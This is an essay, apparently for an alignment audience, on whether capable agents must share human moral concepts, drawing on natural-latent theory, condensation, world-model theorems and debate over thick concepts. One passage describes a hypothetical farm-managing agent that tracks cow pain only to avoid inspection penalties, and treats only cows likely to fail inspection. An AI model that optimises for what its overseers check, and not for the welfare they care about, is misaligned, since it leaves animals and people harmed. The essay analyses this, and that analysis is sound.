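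If Alice's latent is natural, then it is a function of any mediating latent Bob chooses. Suppose Bob's latent left open whether hers was *hot* or *cold*. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so X₁ would sometimes indicate *hot* while X₂ indicated *cold*. But by redundancy, the two observables always indicate the same value. Bob's latent must therefore determine whether hers is *hot* or *cold*.

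The converse also holds, so natural latents are the only ones that Alice can be sure of translating. Bob may choose any latent that mediates, including X₁ itself, since X₁ can't vary with anything once it is fixed. To be a function of every latent Bob might choose, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

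When both agents use natural latents over the same observables, each latent is a function of the other, so the two contain the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also give informal reasons to expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which makes it useful to an agent that can pass only a little information from its observations to its predictions. It is also the largest redundant variable, which makes it useful to an agent that can't rely on any single input.

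This explains why the second farm manager could do without the concept of infection. In the first manager's model, infection mediates between the warm udder and the low milk, but it isn't redundant, because a cow with a warm udder has only an even chance of being infected. The result would be different if X₁ were a month of collar readings, X₂ were a month of milk samples, and either one was almost enough to tell whether the cow was infected. Then any manager's latents that explained the connection between the collar readings and the milk samples would have to contain almost all the information about infection.

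### Two batches of coin flips

Exact redundancy is rare, so the theorem would have little practical use if it didn't tolerate errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. If Bob's latent falls short of mediation by ε_med, and each observable leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where the left side is the uncertainty about her latent that remains for someone who knows his.

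They work through an example with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, since the flips are independent once the bias is known. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches will almost always have the same median unless the coin is close to fair.

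Wentworth and Lorell added up the possibilities by computer and found that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough estimate gives nearly the same answer. A thousand flips measure the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half, which covers 6% of the possible biases. In that range the uncertainty about the median is about one bit, so the average over all biases is about 0.06 bits.

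With ε_med = 0 and ε_red ≈ 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Which side comes up more often is a one-bit question, so the bias provides most of the answer. Any other latent that explains why the two batches resemble each other, by making them independent, must also contain at least 0.88 bits about which side the coin favours, even if no statistician has ever thought of it.

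Carol's median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between batches. Even if we know that heads came up more often, the first batch still helps us predict whether the next will have about 550 heads or 950. The bias is the better candidate, but only over large batches. One flip gives very little information about the bias, so redundancy fails badly if each flip counts as a separate observable.

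### Where the guarantee runs out

The coin example shows that dividing up the observations differently can create or destroy a natural latent. The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob agree on what X₁ and X₂ are, which Wentworth and Lorell assume. This assumption seems harmless for places and times, since two agents can probably agree on what counts as the north end of the barn. It is a bigger assumption when the observables are things like "what she did" and "how he took it", because anyone who divides up events that way has already adopted much of the human scheme of categories.

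Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. For an exact one to exist, X₁ and X₂ must always have the same value of some quantity, such as temperature, and must be independent once that value is known. If every value of X₁ could occur with every value of X₂, no informative variable could be determined without error from either one alone. Approximate natural latents are more common, but each observable must still nearly determine the latent's value.

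The agents' predictions also have to match very closely. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust to Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that even if Alice and Bob make almost the same predictions, their natural latents may not contain almost the same information. Its counterexample mixes two different probability distributions. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) offers a partial solution. Suppose a firm averages several models of share prices, and "market conditions" is a natural latent in the average. If it stays natural however the firm weights the models, then it is natural in each of them. It won't stay natural if one of the models outputs random numbers, because that model ignores market conditions. An agent could similarly check whether its own concepts stay natural however it weights its hypotheses, but only across the hypotheses it has thought of.

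Even when all the conditions hold, Bob may have no variable that corresponds to Alice's. The theorem guarantees that his latent determines hers, but the function from one to the other could be extremely complicated. For example, Bob could be the machine that represents the world as quantum fields, which has no variable for temperature even though the state of its fields determines the temperature of every cow. Of the four senses of having a concept, the theorem establishes only the weakest, presence. Showing that Bob also has a distinct variable for the concept depends on the informal argument about agents with limited capacity for information.

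Machine-learning researchers study a version of this question, usually called *identifiability*. They assume that hidden concepts generated the data and ask whether a model trained on the data must recover them. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that the concepts can be recovered when the data contain classes that differ in enough ways, without assuming the type of concept or how the concepts produce the data. When the classes are less varied, comparing some of them can still identify some of the concepts.

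*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves a result about networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If the possible next tokens differ from one another in enough independent ways, and the text so far almost determines the values of the hidden concepts, then the network's internal representation of the text is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of those values. The second condition resembles redundancy. The representation therefore contains the concepts, but they may be blended together, and a researcher would have to separate them.

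If human concepts helped to generate human writing, these results are encouraging for anyone looking for those concepts in a system trained on it. The results don't support the claim that an agent trained on collar readings will have the concept of theft, because they take the list of true hidden concepts as given.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, drops the assumption that there is one latent to translate and concerns how an agent should organise everything it knows. Abram Demski's essay *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an information desk. Each visitor brings one or more questions from a fixed list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the only aim in organising the notebooks is to minimise the total amount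 of text fetched.

Ordinary data compression would be a bad way to write these notebooks. It minimises the total length of the text, often by mixing everything together, so a clerk would have to fetch and unpack all of it to answer any question. Writing a separate, complete answer to each question would give visitors with several questions the same material more than once. Demski gives the example of fluid mechanics and population dynamics, which both use differential equations. It is more efficient to put differential equations in a third notebook and tag it for both subjects.

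Suppose the desk is on the farm, and visitors ask about three cows. Each cow's record lists which of two feed deliveries the herd got and whether that cow is limping. The four facts, which are the delivery and whether each of the three cows is limping, are independent and as unpredictable as a fair coin, so each is worth one bit. If each notebook holds one cow's complete record, the clerk must retrieve four bits for a visitor who asks about two cows, although the answer contains only three, because the delivery appears twice. If the delivery has its own notebook, tagged for all three cows, the clerk retrieves only three bits. Whichever cows a visitor asks about, the clerk then retrieves exactly as many bits as the answer contains. Eisenstat calls this a *perfect condensation*.

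In the mathematical version, the questions become *given variables* and the notebooks become latent variables. The amount of information a reader must go through to answer a set of questions is the sum of the entropies of the latents that contribute to it, each conditional on the more general latents. Eisenstat's *objectivity theorem* concerns two agents that have condensed the same given variables. For any set of questions, each agent has a collection of latents that contribute to all of them. If both condensations are perfect, the two collections determine each other completely. If the condensations are only approximately perfect, the collections determine each other approximately.

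A natural latent has to meet strict conditions, but the other agent's knowledge can be organised however badly, as long as its latents explain the connection between the observables. The objectivity theorem requires both agents to be well organised, but they then agree about a whole system of concepts at different levels of generality. Neither theory separates concepts that always go together. If *infected* and *hungry* bore on exactly the same questions, Eisenstat's theory would put them in one notebook, and the agents could still divide its contents differently.

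The given variables can also be questions that interest the agent, rather than observations. Demski prefers to think of them this way, partly because dividing observations into variables already imposes some concepts on them. Whether a moral category is useful to an agent then depends on its questions. A record of who wronged whom could greatly reduce what an agent has to look up to answer who is angry with whom, who owes whom and who will go to court, but it would be useless to an agent that answers questions about milk. Eisenstat doesn't believe that there is one correct way to represent the world, and thinks of concepts as things agents have in common. But Demski notes that the mathematics doesn't reflect this view, since it picks out a correct set of latents once somebody has chosen the questions.

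Some information can't be condensed in a way that is best for every question. Suppose two switches control a light, and flipping either one turns it on or off. If both switches are set at random, knowing the position of one doesn't help predict the position of the other or whether the light is on, but any two of these three facts determine the third. The three facts therefore contain only two bits in total. If each fact is stored separately, answering a question about all three requires reading three bits. If only the switch positions are stored, answering a question about the light alone requires reading two bits instead of one.

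Demski has other reservations about the theory. It ignores computation time, since the clerks can follow any instructions instantly, and its rules for fetching notebooks seem artificial. If visitors could ask only one question each, the best policy would be to write every answer separately, and two desks would have no shared concepts to agree on. So the agreement depends on an assumption about how agents use what they know, and it isn't obvious that real agents use it that way.

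Work in 2026 clarified how condensation relates to natural latents. Any natural latent yields a simple condensation, in which one notebook holds the shared information and each observable has its own notebook for the rest of its information. A condensation also yields a natural latent, but of a weaker kind. An agent can work it out from all the observables except one, though perhaps not from a single observable. The result that two natural latents agree is a special case of the objectivity theorem.

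Eisenstat has also looked for conditions that suit large collections of observations, where an agent can infer a latent from any large enough share of the observations that the latent affects. If different latents affect clearly different sets of observations, he expects the concepts of two good condensers to match one to one. If the sets are harder to tell apart, each of one agent's concepts should correspond to a few of the other's. In a picture of a tree, for example, the shape of the whole tree and the shape of a large branch affect many of the same points, so one agent's *tree* might correspond to the other's *trunk* and *large branch* together. He considers the theory unfinished and wants more realistic examples to test it on.

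### Distressed and wronged

*Distressed* and *wronged* are both morally salient, and we can test each against the two conditions for a natural latent. For *distressed*, let X₁ be a recording of a cow's heart rate and hormone levels over several hours, and X₂ a recording of her calls and movements over the same hours.

A yes-or-no variable for distress leaves some of the connection between recordings of a cow's calls and her heart rate unexplained. A cow that has lost her calf and a cow that has seen a dog may both be distressed, but they probably differ in their calls and in how long their hearts race. A variable for the kind and degree of distress would explain more of that connection, so the natural concept may be finer than the everyday one.

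Redundancy is also only approximate, since a cow's heart rate rises when she runs for pleasure. Suppose that cows are distressed half the time, and that each recording alone identifies distress correctly in 95% of cases, with mistakes equally likely in both directions. Each recording leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. Even if the other agent's latent mediates perfectly, the bound is a weak 0.57 bits out of one. At 99% accuracy it falls to about 0.16 bits. So *distressed* is a reasonable candidate for a shared concept if the observables are rich, but a poor one if they are a few seconds of sensor data.

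*Wronged* does much worse on similar evidence. Let X₁ be a recording of a neighbour leading a heifer out of a field at night, and let X₂ be a recording of the field's owner over the following month. The first recording doesn't show whether the neighbour had permission. The second may show nothing, because the owner may never count his herd, or it may show him complaining about a heifer he has forgotten selling. So neither recording determines whether he was wronged. The category also doesn't mediate between the recordings, because an owner who lost a heifer to a thief and an owner whose brother broke a promise have both been wronged, but their lives look quite different before and after the event.

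The result could change with different observables. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are long interviews with two villagers who know all the facts and grew up with the same property rules. Each interview would probably reveal whether the village thinks the owner was wronged. A richer variable, covering the facts of the case and the village's rules, might also explain most of what the interviews have in common. If an agent predicted both interviews well and its latents explained why they agree, those latents would have to contain the village's verdict, though perhaps not as a separate variable. The same events could lead to a different verdict in a village with different rules.

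## What acting on the world requires an agent to distinguish

A farm manager has to act as well as predict. It opens gates and orders medicines, and since 1970 researchers have tried to prove that no agent can do such things well without a model of the world. If they are right, we can ask whether that model has to represent anything like pain or theft.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a regulator that responds to events to keep some outcome steady. On the farm, the event S might be the weather, the response R a fan speed, and the outcome Z the temperature in the barn. The event and the response together determine the outcome, and the regulator succeeds to the extent that it makes the outcome predictable,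 meaning that the entropy H(Z) is small.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same event in the same way. Suppose a regulator sometimes runs a barn's fan fast on hot days, which leaves the barn at 15 degrees, and sometimes slowly, which leaves it at 20. If one of these temperatures is more common overall, the regulator could make the temperature more predictable by choosing the speed that produces it more often, so it isn't one of the best. With one of the best regulators, every response to a hot day leads to the same temperature, so the regulator can keep one response and drop the others. Its behavior is then a function from events to responses, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They conclude that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

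This is a very weak sense of "model". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the function can be constant. If one fan speed happens to be best in all weathers, a fan stuck at that speed counts as a model of the weather. The measure of success, predictability, is also odd, since a barn always at 40 degrees scores as well as one always at 15. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth says the 1970 paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematics paper.

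Researchers in artificial life have also built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) replace the original good regulator theorem with one showing that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment. But if having a model depends on an observer's interpretation, the theorem can't establish which concepts an agent uses.

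### What a general agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues get a stronger conclusion by requiring the agent to achieve many goals instead of one. They assume that the world has finitely many states, the agent always sees which state the world is in and can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

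They then show how to work out the agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose we want to know how likely a certain cow is to enter the milking robot when the manager sounds a chime. We ask the manager to switch on a green or a red light and then sound the chime ten times. If it chooses green, it succeeds when the cow comes at most k times, and if it chooses red, it succeeds when she comes more than k times. If the true probability is 0.7, she comes at most six times with probability 0.35 and at most seven times with probability 0.62. A competent manager therefore chooses red for every k up to 6 and green from 7 onwards. From the point at which it switches, we can infer that the probability is about 0.7 without looking inside the manager.

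If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent that can pursue longer goals must have more accurate knowledge. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, the same agent's error could be almost five times P, so it could be competent in this sense and still know almost nothing about a rare disease.

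The theorem also applies only when the agent's goals take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can perfectly achieve goals that depend only on its next action, even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. They could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from these agents, and the model became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

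This theorem establishes only presence, one of the four senses of having a concept. It shows that an agent's behavior contains information about how the world changes, but not that the agent has a distinct variable for anything or uses a model to plan. The recovered probabilities also don't determine what causes what within a single moment. If a cow's lameness and stress always change together, the agent could achieve every goal without knowing which causes the other.

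### Chance, hidden states and partial models

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that an agent can't avoid learning about the world by acting at random if δ, the fraction by which it may fall short of the best agent, is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that tosses a coin between red and green always does at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing.

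Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can see the state of the world. His theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can achieve these goals by making one good bet and then acting at random until the right situation has come up often enough. It needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed, but it may never find out whether its bet succeeded. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that could see nothing wouldn't need to know anything about the hidden world.

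In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav study agents that see only part of an environment that regularly restarts. They recover a model of how the agent's observations change. For a farm manager, this would be a model of how collar readings and milk weights change, and it need not include whatever causes them.

Other results show that an agent needs to model only part of the world. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) study *affordances*, the actions that a situation makes possible for a particular agent. For example, a robot arm can pick up a block if nothing is on top of it. The paper proves that an agent that is good at tasks built from such actions must encode a model of what those actions do, but need not model anything else. In a test with three blocks,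 a planner that considered only available actions finished in five steps on average, while one that considered every action failed to finish within ten. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent has to model only the transitions that matter for what it does.

An agent with a single goal needs still less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much we learn about an environment from being told the best policy for one goal. With n states and m actions there are mⁿ policies, since a policy picks one action for each state. If we start with no idea how the environment works, each policy is equally likely to be the best one, so learning which it is gives us

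n log₂ m bits.

On a farm with three states and two actions, that is 3 bits, whereas a full description of how the farm works would take 12 separate probabilities. The amount is the same for any goal that prefers some states to others, so a manager that maximises milk and one that minimises it both have 3 bits of information about the farm. We therefore can't infer from the result which facts an agent knows. The result also assumes that every set of transition probabilities is equally likely. On a real farm, the same action is best in large groups of states, so a policy could take far fewer bits to describe.

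### What an agent has to remember

An agent that can't see everything that matters has to remember some of what it saw earlier. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must work out from experience which of several environments it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same visible situation, and the wrong action is bad enough, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in each.

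Yamin and colleagues tested this with a game in which a corridor leads to a junction with an upper and a lower arm. In some rounds, the up and down controls are swapped without warning. An agent that picked an arm at random would succeed half the time. A neural network without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, partly because it wavered between the arms at the junction, while networks with memory succeeded 75 to 88% of the time. Yamin and colleagues then tried to read from each network's internal state whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the junction, they did no better than chance. Once the networks with memory had tried an arm and come back, a simple linear readout was right at least 97% of the time. These networks had a distinct variable for the hidden condition, which is more than the theorem requires.

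In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a more general result about bets. Suppose a cow coughs once. She has an 80% chance of being ill tomorrow if there is an outbreak, and a 20% chance otherwise. The cough sounds the same either way, so a manager that doesn't remember whether there is an outbreak has to make the same bet in both cases. If half the coughs happen during outbreaks, it wins half its bets, when it could have won 80% by remembering. Nayebi measures *regret* as the share of achievable success that an agent misses, which here is 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 0.375.

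In general, suppose each right bet would succeed with probability at least ½ + γ, and an agent's memory confuses a fraction q of the pairs of situations that call for opposite bets. Then its average regret is at least

2γq / (1 + 2γ).

In the cough example, γ = 0.3 and q = 1, which gives 0.375 again. Nayebi's agents can act at random and see only part of the world, and they need to do well only on average. Simple bets show only which outcome an agent considers more likely. Two managers that give a lame cow a 60% and a 90% chance of recovery will both bet on recovery. To find the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the cow's recovery and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning.

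### Variables that resemble emotions

Nayebi applies his result to agents whose circumstances change between what he calls *regimes*, such as an outbreak and normal times. If the right bets differ between regimes and the latest observation doesn't show which regime the agent is in, a competent agent's memory must contain that information. He compares these persistent memory variables to "functional primitives of emotion", because a mood like fear also lasts for a while and influences many decisions at once.

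The proof shows that the agent's memory must differ between regimes whenever the difference reverses a confident bet. It doesn't show that the agent has a single variable for the regime, because the information could be spread throughout its memory. It also doesn't show that this information affects attention or learning, as emotions do in people. A heating controller that must remember whether it is in summer or winter mode meets the condition, but few people would say it has moods.

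The proof also gives no reason to expect an agent to have human emotional categories. A manager might need to distinguish outbreaks from normal times without having anything that corresponds to fear, and its regimes might group situations that frighten people with ones that bore them. Nayebi says his claim is about functional organisation and makes no claim about consciousness, which leaves open whether such a state would feel like anything.

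### Where the categories come from

Most of these theorems begin with a list of states that somebody has already chosen.

| Result | What the agent must do well | What we can recover | What somebody chose in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Keep one outcome predictable | A function from events to responses | Events, responses and outcomes |
| Richens and colleagues | Achieve many goals of several steps | The probability of each next state | States and actions |
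| Cifuentes | The same, with chance and limited sight | The probability of each next hidden state | Hidden states, observations and actions |
| Goyal and Yadav | Achieve many goals, with restarts | How observations change | Observations and actions |
| Khetarpal and colleagues | Complete tasks using available actions | The results of those actions | States and available actions |
| Harwood and colleagues | Maximise one reward | An amount of information | States and actions |
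| Yamin and colleagues | Pursue goals in several environments | Which environment it is in, if that changes the right action | States, actions and environments |
| Nayebi | Win bets about future observations | Which histories call for opposite bets | Observations, actions and bets |

We can use Richens and colleagues' theorem to work out how accurately an agent must predict changes between the listed states, but not whether the agent would have divided the world into those states itself. An agent that stored "infected or hungry, but not both" in place of "hungry" could make the same choices, because relabelling the states doesn't change the probabilities of moving between them.

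We can leave pain off the list only if something else on it captures pain's effects. The theorem assumes that the present state contains everything that affects the next one. If pain changes how a cow will walk tomorrow, and nothing else on the list captures that effect, the assumption is false. The list could capture the effect by recording the activity of every nerve, with no entry for pain.

Nayebi's result depends less on such a list, because his bets concern observations and actions. He also proves that two agents that do almost perfectly on the same bets, and remember no more than they need to, must sort their histories into the same groups. This resembles the uniqueness of causal states, except that the groups depend on the choice of bets. As Nayebi acknowledges, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

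### States an agent can merge

An agent with limited memory has a reason to ignore differences that don't affect its goals. Computer scientists have an exact test, called *bisimulation*, for when it can do so without any loss. Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a,

r(s, a) = r(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every group C of bisimilar states,

where r is the immediate reward and P(C | s, a) is the chance that the next state belongs to C. The definition looks circular, but there is a simple way to apply it. We begin by putting states with the same rewards into the same group. Then we split any group whose members have different chances of moving to the other groups, and repeat until there is nothing left to split. Suppose a manager's only goal is milk. A healthy cow and a cow in the first hours of an infection start in the same group, because they give the same amount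 today. The next round separates them, because the infected cow will probably give less tomorrow.

Other tests let an agent merge even more. Yamin and colleagues call two environments *control-equivalent* if the same actions are nearly the best in both, for every goal and in every state. An agent can treat them alike even if they pay different rewards. A model is *value-equivalent* if it gives the right rewards and the right average value for the states that follow each action, even if it is wrong about the states themselves. In symbols,

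Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

for every way v of valuing states that the agent needs to consider. If half the cows will give 25 litres tomorrow and half will give 35, a model in which every cow gives 30 is value-equivalent for a manager that only wants to know the expected total. DeepMind's MuZero program learned to play chess and Go at a very high level with a model trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, and nobody trained the model to reconstruct the board.

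Suppose that 10% of the cows have chronic pain that doesn't affect their milk, today or later, whatever the manager does. Cows with and without this pain are bisimilar for a manager whose only goal is milk. It loses nothing by merging them, and if there is any penalty for using memory, it does better to merge them. If treating a cow's pain costs 2, the manager won't treat any of the cows.

An inspector changes this. Say the expected penalty is 10 for each untreated case of pain. The manager has three options:

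- If it treats no cows, it pays 0.1 × 10 = 1 per cow on average.
- If it treats every cow, it pays 2 per cow.
- If it can tell which cows are in pain and treats only those, it pays 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per cow.

Knowing which cows are in pain saves the manager 0.8 per cow, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on a perfect test. Even an imperfect test would help. A camera that detected 90% of the cows in pain and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would bring the average cost to 0.37, before the cost of the camera. In general, if a fraction q of cows are in pain, the penalty is L and treatment costs c, a perfect test saves

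min(qL, c) − q × min(L, c).

Knowing which cows are in pain saves the manager nothing if the penalty is less than the cost of treatment, because the manager would then leave a cow untreated even if it knew she was in pain. The saving is also zero if every cow is in pain. So whether the manager has a reason to track pain depends partly on the penalty, the cost of treatment and how common pain is.

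The manager also has a reason to track only what leads to a penalty. If the inspector looks for limping, the manager can leave a cow with a painful tooth untreated without being penalized, while a cow with a stiff but painless leg may be worth treating. The manager then needs the category *likely to fail inspection*, which overlaps with pain much as *likely to be reclaimed* overlaps with theft. Even a manager that tracks pain perfectly need not care about it. If the inspections stopped for good, the manager would have no further reason to treat the cows or tell them apart.

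Treating different cows as the same is riskier for an agent that doesn't know its future goals. If the farmer might ask it tomorrow to find the cows in pain, it has a reason to keep the distinction today, even before there is an inspector. The theorem of Richens and colleagues has a similar effect because its wide range of goals includes reaching any state on the list. An agent that has to pursue all of those goals can't safely merge two states just because they give the same amount of milk.

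### Do goals choose from a fixed set of concepts?

Wentworth thinks an agent's aims affect which concepts it uses but not which concepts are available, although the farm calculation might suggest that concepts depend entirely on aims. An alien that watched the Earth but didn't care about anything on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree, just like an alien that had never seen the Earth. But he expects the available concepts to form a roughly *discrete* set that doesn't depend on anyone's values. An agent may or may not use the concept of a tree, but there is no natural concept that is only slightly different from it. If he is right, we could define human concepts precisely without a detailed theory of what people want.

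One critic objects that small changes in an agent's values, senses or methods of thought should change its concepts only slightly. The critic compares concepts to the colours in a compressed picture. Suppose a program has to reproduce a photograph of a dog as accurately as possible using only 100 colours. The colours it chooses change slightly if it measures error differently, if it uses a cruder search, or if the dog turns its head.

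Wentworth replies that small differences like these don't matter much. He imagines a plot with six clusters of points, arranged in two rows of three. Different methods will place the cluster centres slightly differently. One method may find all six clusters, while another finds only the two rows or three columns, but there is no smooth series of groupings between six clusters and two.

His reply is convincing when there are gaps between the clusters, but a photograph with gradual shading may have no gaps, and pain may not have any either. Suppose pain varies evenly in severity from 0 to 1, and the expected penalty for leaving a cow untreated is 10 times the severity of her pain. If treatment still costs 2, the manager should treat every cow whose pain is above 0.2. Doubling the penalty moves the boundary to 0.1, and smaller increases move it to points in between. The category *cow worth treating*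 therefore changes smoothly with the manager's aims. Wentworth could answer that the natural concept is the severity of pain, which stays the same, and that the manager's aims only determine where to draw a line on it. But many morally salient categories also depend on where somebody draws a line, as when people ask how much pressure makes consent invalid.

A discrete set can also be very large. There are 203 ways to sort six clusters into groups, and a method based only on distances will cover just a few of them. An agent's aims could favour any of the others, as with the meerkats' third alarm call. Even if the world fixes every basic cluster, an agent that knew them all might never group a kick with an unanswered letter.

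## Whether moral categories follow a pattern an outsider could learn

It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to forget a person when inviting guests to a party, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap usually isn't being cruel. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* takes these examples from the philosopher Margaret Little, who thought nobody could say what cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. If she is right, an agent could watch any number of cruel acts and still have no pattern for identifying the next one.

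*Cruel* is a standard example of a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term in 1985, calls the use of these concepts "world-guided and action-guiding" (quoted in Davis 2022, *Thick concepts and reasons for action*). Whether someone was cruel depends on what they did and why, and the fact that an act would be cruel is usually a reason not to do it. *Courageous*, *tactful*, *selfish* and *lewd* are also thick. Someone who has no objection to lewd jokes can often tell which jokes other people would call lewd, so applying a thick concept doesn't require sharing the values behind it.

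### McDowell's outsider

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that a thick term combines a description with an attitude. Some words do seem to work this way. An ethnic slur for Germans refers to Germans and expresses contempt for them, so an outsider who felt no contempt could still predict whom it applies to by checking nationality. If *cruel* worked like this, an agent with no moral outlook could learn the description and ignore the condemnation.

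In 1981 John McDowell argued that value concepts don't work like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out his "disentangling argument" in steps, which are roughly these:

1. If a value concept consisted of an attitude plus a description that fits exactly the same things, someone could learn what the concept applies to, including new cases, without understanding its evaluative point.
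2. Nobody could learn this without understanding its evaluative point.
3. So value concepts don't consist of an attitude plus such a description.

McDowell's outsider does not even try to understand why a community admires a virtue. McDowell sees no difficulty in predicting how people use a virtue term without sharing their admiration for the virtue, but he doubts that anyone could do it "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration" (quoted in Elstein and Hurka, *From thick to thin*, 2009). Williams similarly held that an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of a word such as *chaste*, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*.

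The second premise gets most of its support from examples. Simon Kirchin, whom Väyrynen also quotes, points out that it might be cruel to refuse chocolate to a young child who desperately wants it. It can be kind to refuse if the chocolate might rot her teeth, but kinder to share it anyway if someone has just hurt her feelings. Kirchin thinks such variations could continue indefinitely. His case shows that a rule about sharing food would fail, but not that a rule would fail if it also took account of the child's teeth, her mood and the adult's reasons. McDowell asks readers to imagine an outsider who can't keep up with the community. Many find this plausible, but he doesn't test whether an outsider could keep up.

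### A claim about learners and a claim about acts

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, separates the claim that outsiders couldn't learn a value concept from the claim that the concept is *shapeless*. *Cruel*, for example, is shapeless if no similarity that we can state in non-evaluative terms unites all and only the cruel acts. Shapelessness would explain why an outsider fails to learn the concept, since there would be no pattern to find, but an outsider could also fail because the pattern is too complicated to notice.

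The pattern also needn't be part of what the word means. People used the word "water" for centuries before chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Similarly, cruel acts might share some property that nobody has discovered yet. If moral categories are shapeless, there is no such property to discover. Shapelessness is therefore a much stronger claim than the claim that *cruel* has no non-evaluative definition, and Roberts grants that nothing McDowell says establishes it.

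Most philosophers accept that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way, a principle called *supervenience*. McDowell argued that cruel acts could still lack a shared pattern, because supervenience doesn't require situations with the same moral verdict to be similar in any other way.

Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts settle whether an act is cruel. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of these facts, and supervenience requires only that each combination always get the same verdict. A table filled in by a million coin tosses would meet this requirement. Nearly all possible tables are as patternless as that one, because there are far too few short rules to describe more than a tiny fraction of them. An agent that had seen the verdicts on 1,000 combinations, and had no reason to prefer one table to another, would know nothing about the rest.

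### How people learn from examples

People learn to recognise cruelty from far fewer examples than there are possible cases. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that moral concepts therefore can't be shapeless, meaning that the cases they cover must share some descriptive pattern. Our moral judgments respond to descriptive information in an orderly way. Suppose we learn that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. If we later learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first judgment.

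*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) reconstructs and opposes an argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith. People have finite minds and see a limited number of cases, yet they can apply a concept correctly to new ones. According to the argument, the best explanation is that the cases have something in common that people have picked up. What they share might be very complicated, or it might be a list of alternatives. For example, every game might have at least one of several properties, even if no single property belongs to them all.

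One reply that Tsu collects is that if the common pattern is simple enough to learn, it is strange that nobody has stated it. Psychological research also suggests that people learn many concepts from typical examples, which is why they recognise a robin as a bird faster than a penguin. Or they may learn rules with exceptions, such as that birds fly unless they are penguins. But these replies do not help McDowell much. A computer program can use typical examples and rules with exceptions, so an outsider could learn a concept from either, even if no single property is shared by every case. Tsu's example of jade, a name people give to two quite different minerals, does not help much either, because an outsider could easily learn a list of two minerals.

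Tsu's better reply draws on McDowell's own view that competent speakers share interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who dances in colourful clothes for his parents. Someone raised in Chinese culture might recognise this as filial piety, while an outsider might watch it several times without seeing why the term applies. Acts of filial piety may seem similar only to people who already respond to them in certain ways.

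The success of human learners, like the speed at which babies learn words, is therefore weak evidence about agents that don't start with human expectations. But those expectations are facts about human brains, and the argument doesn't rule out an outsider studying them.

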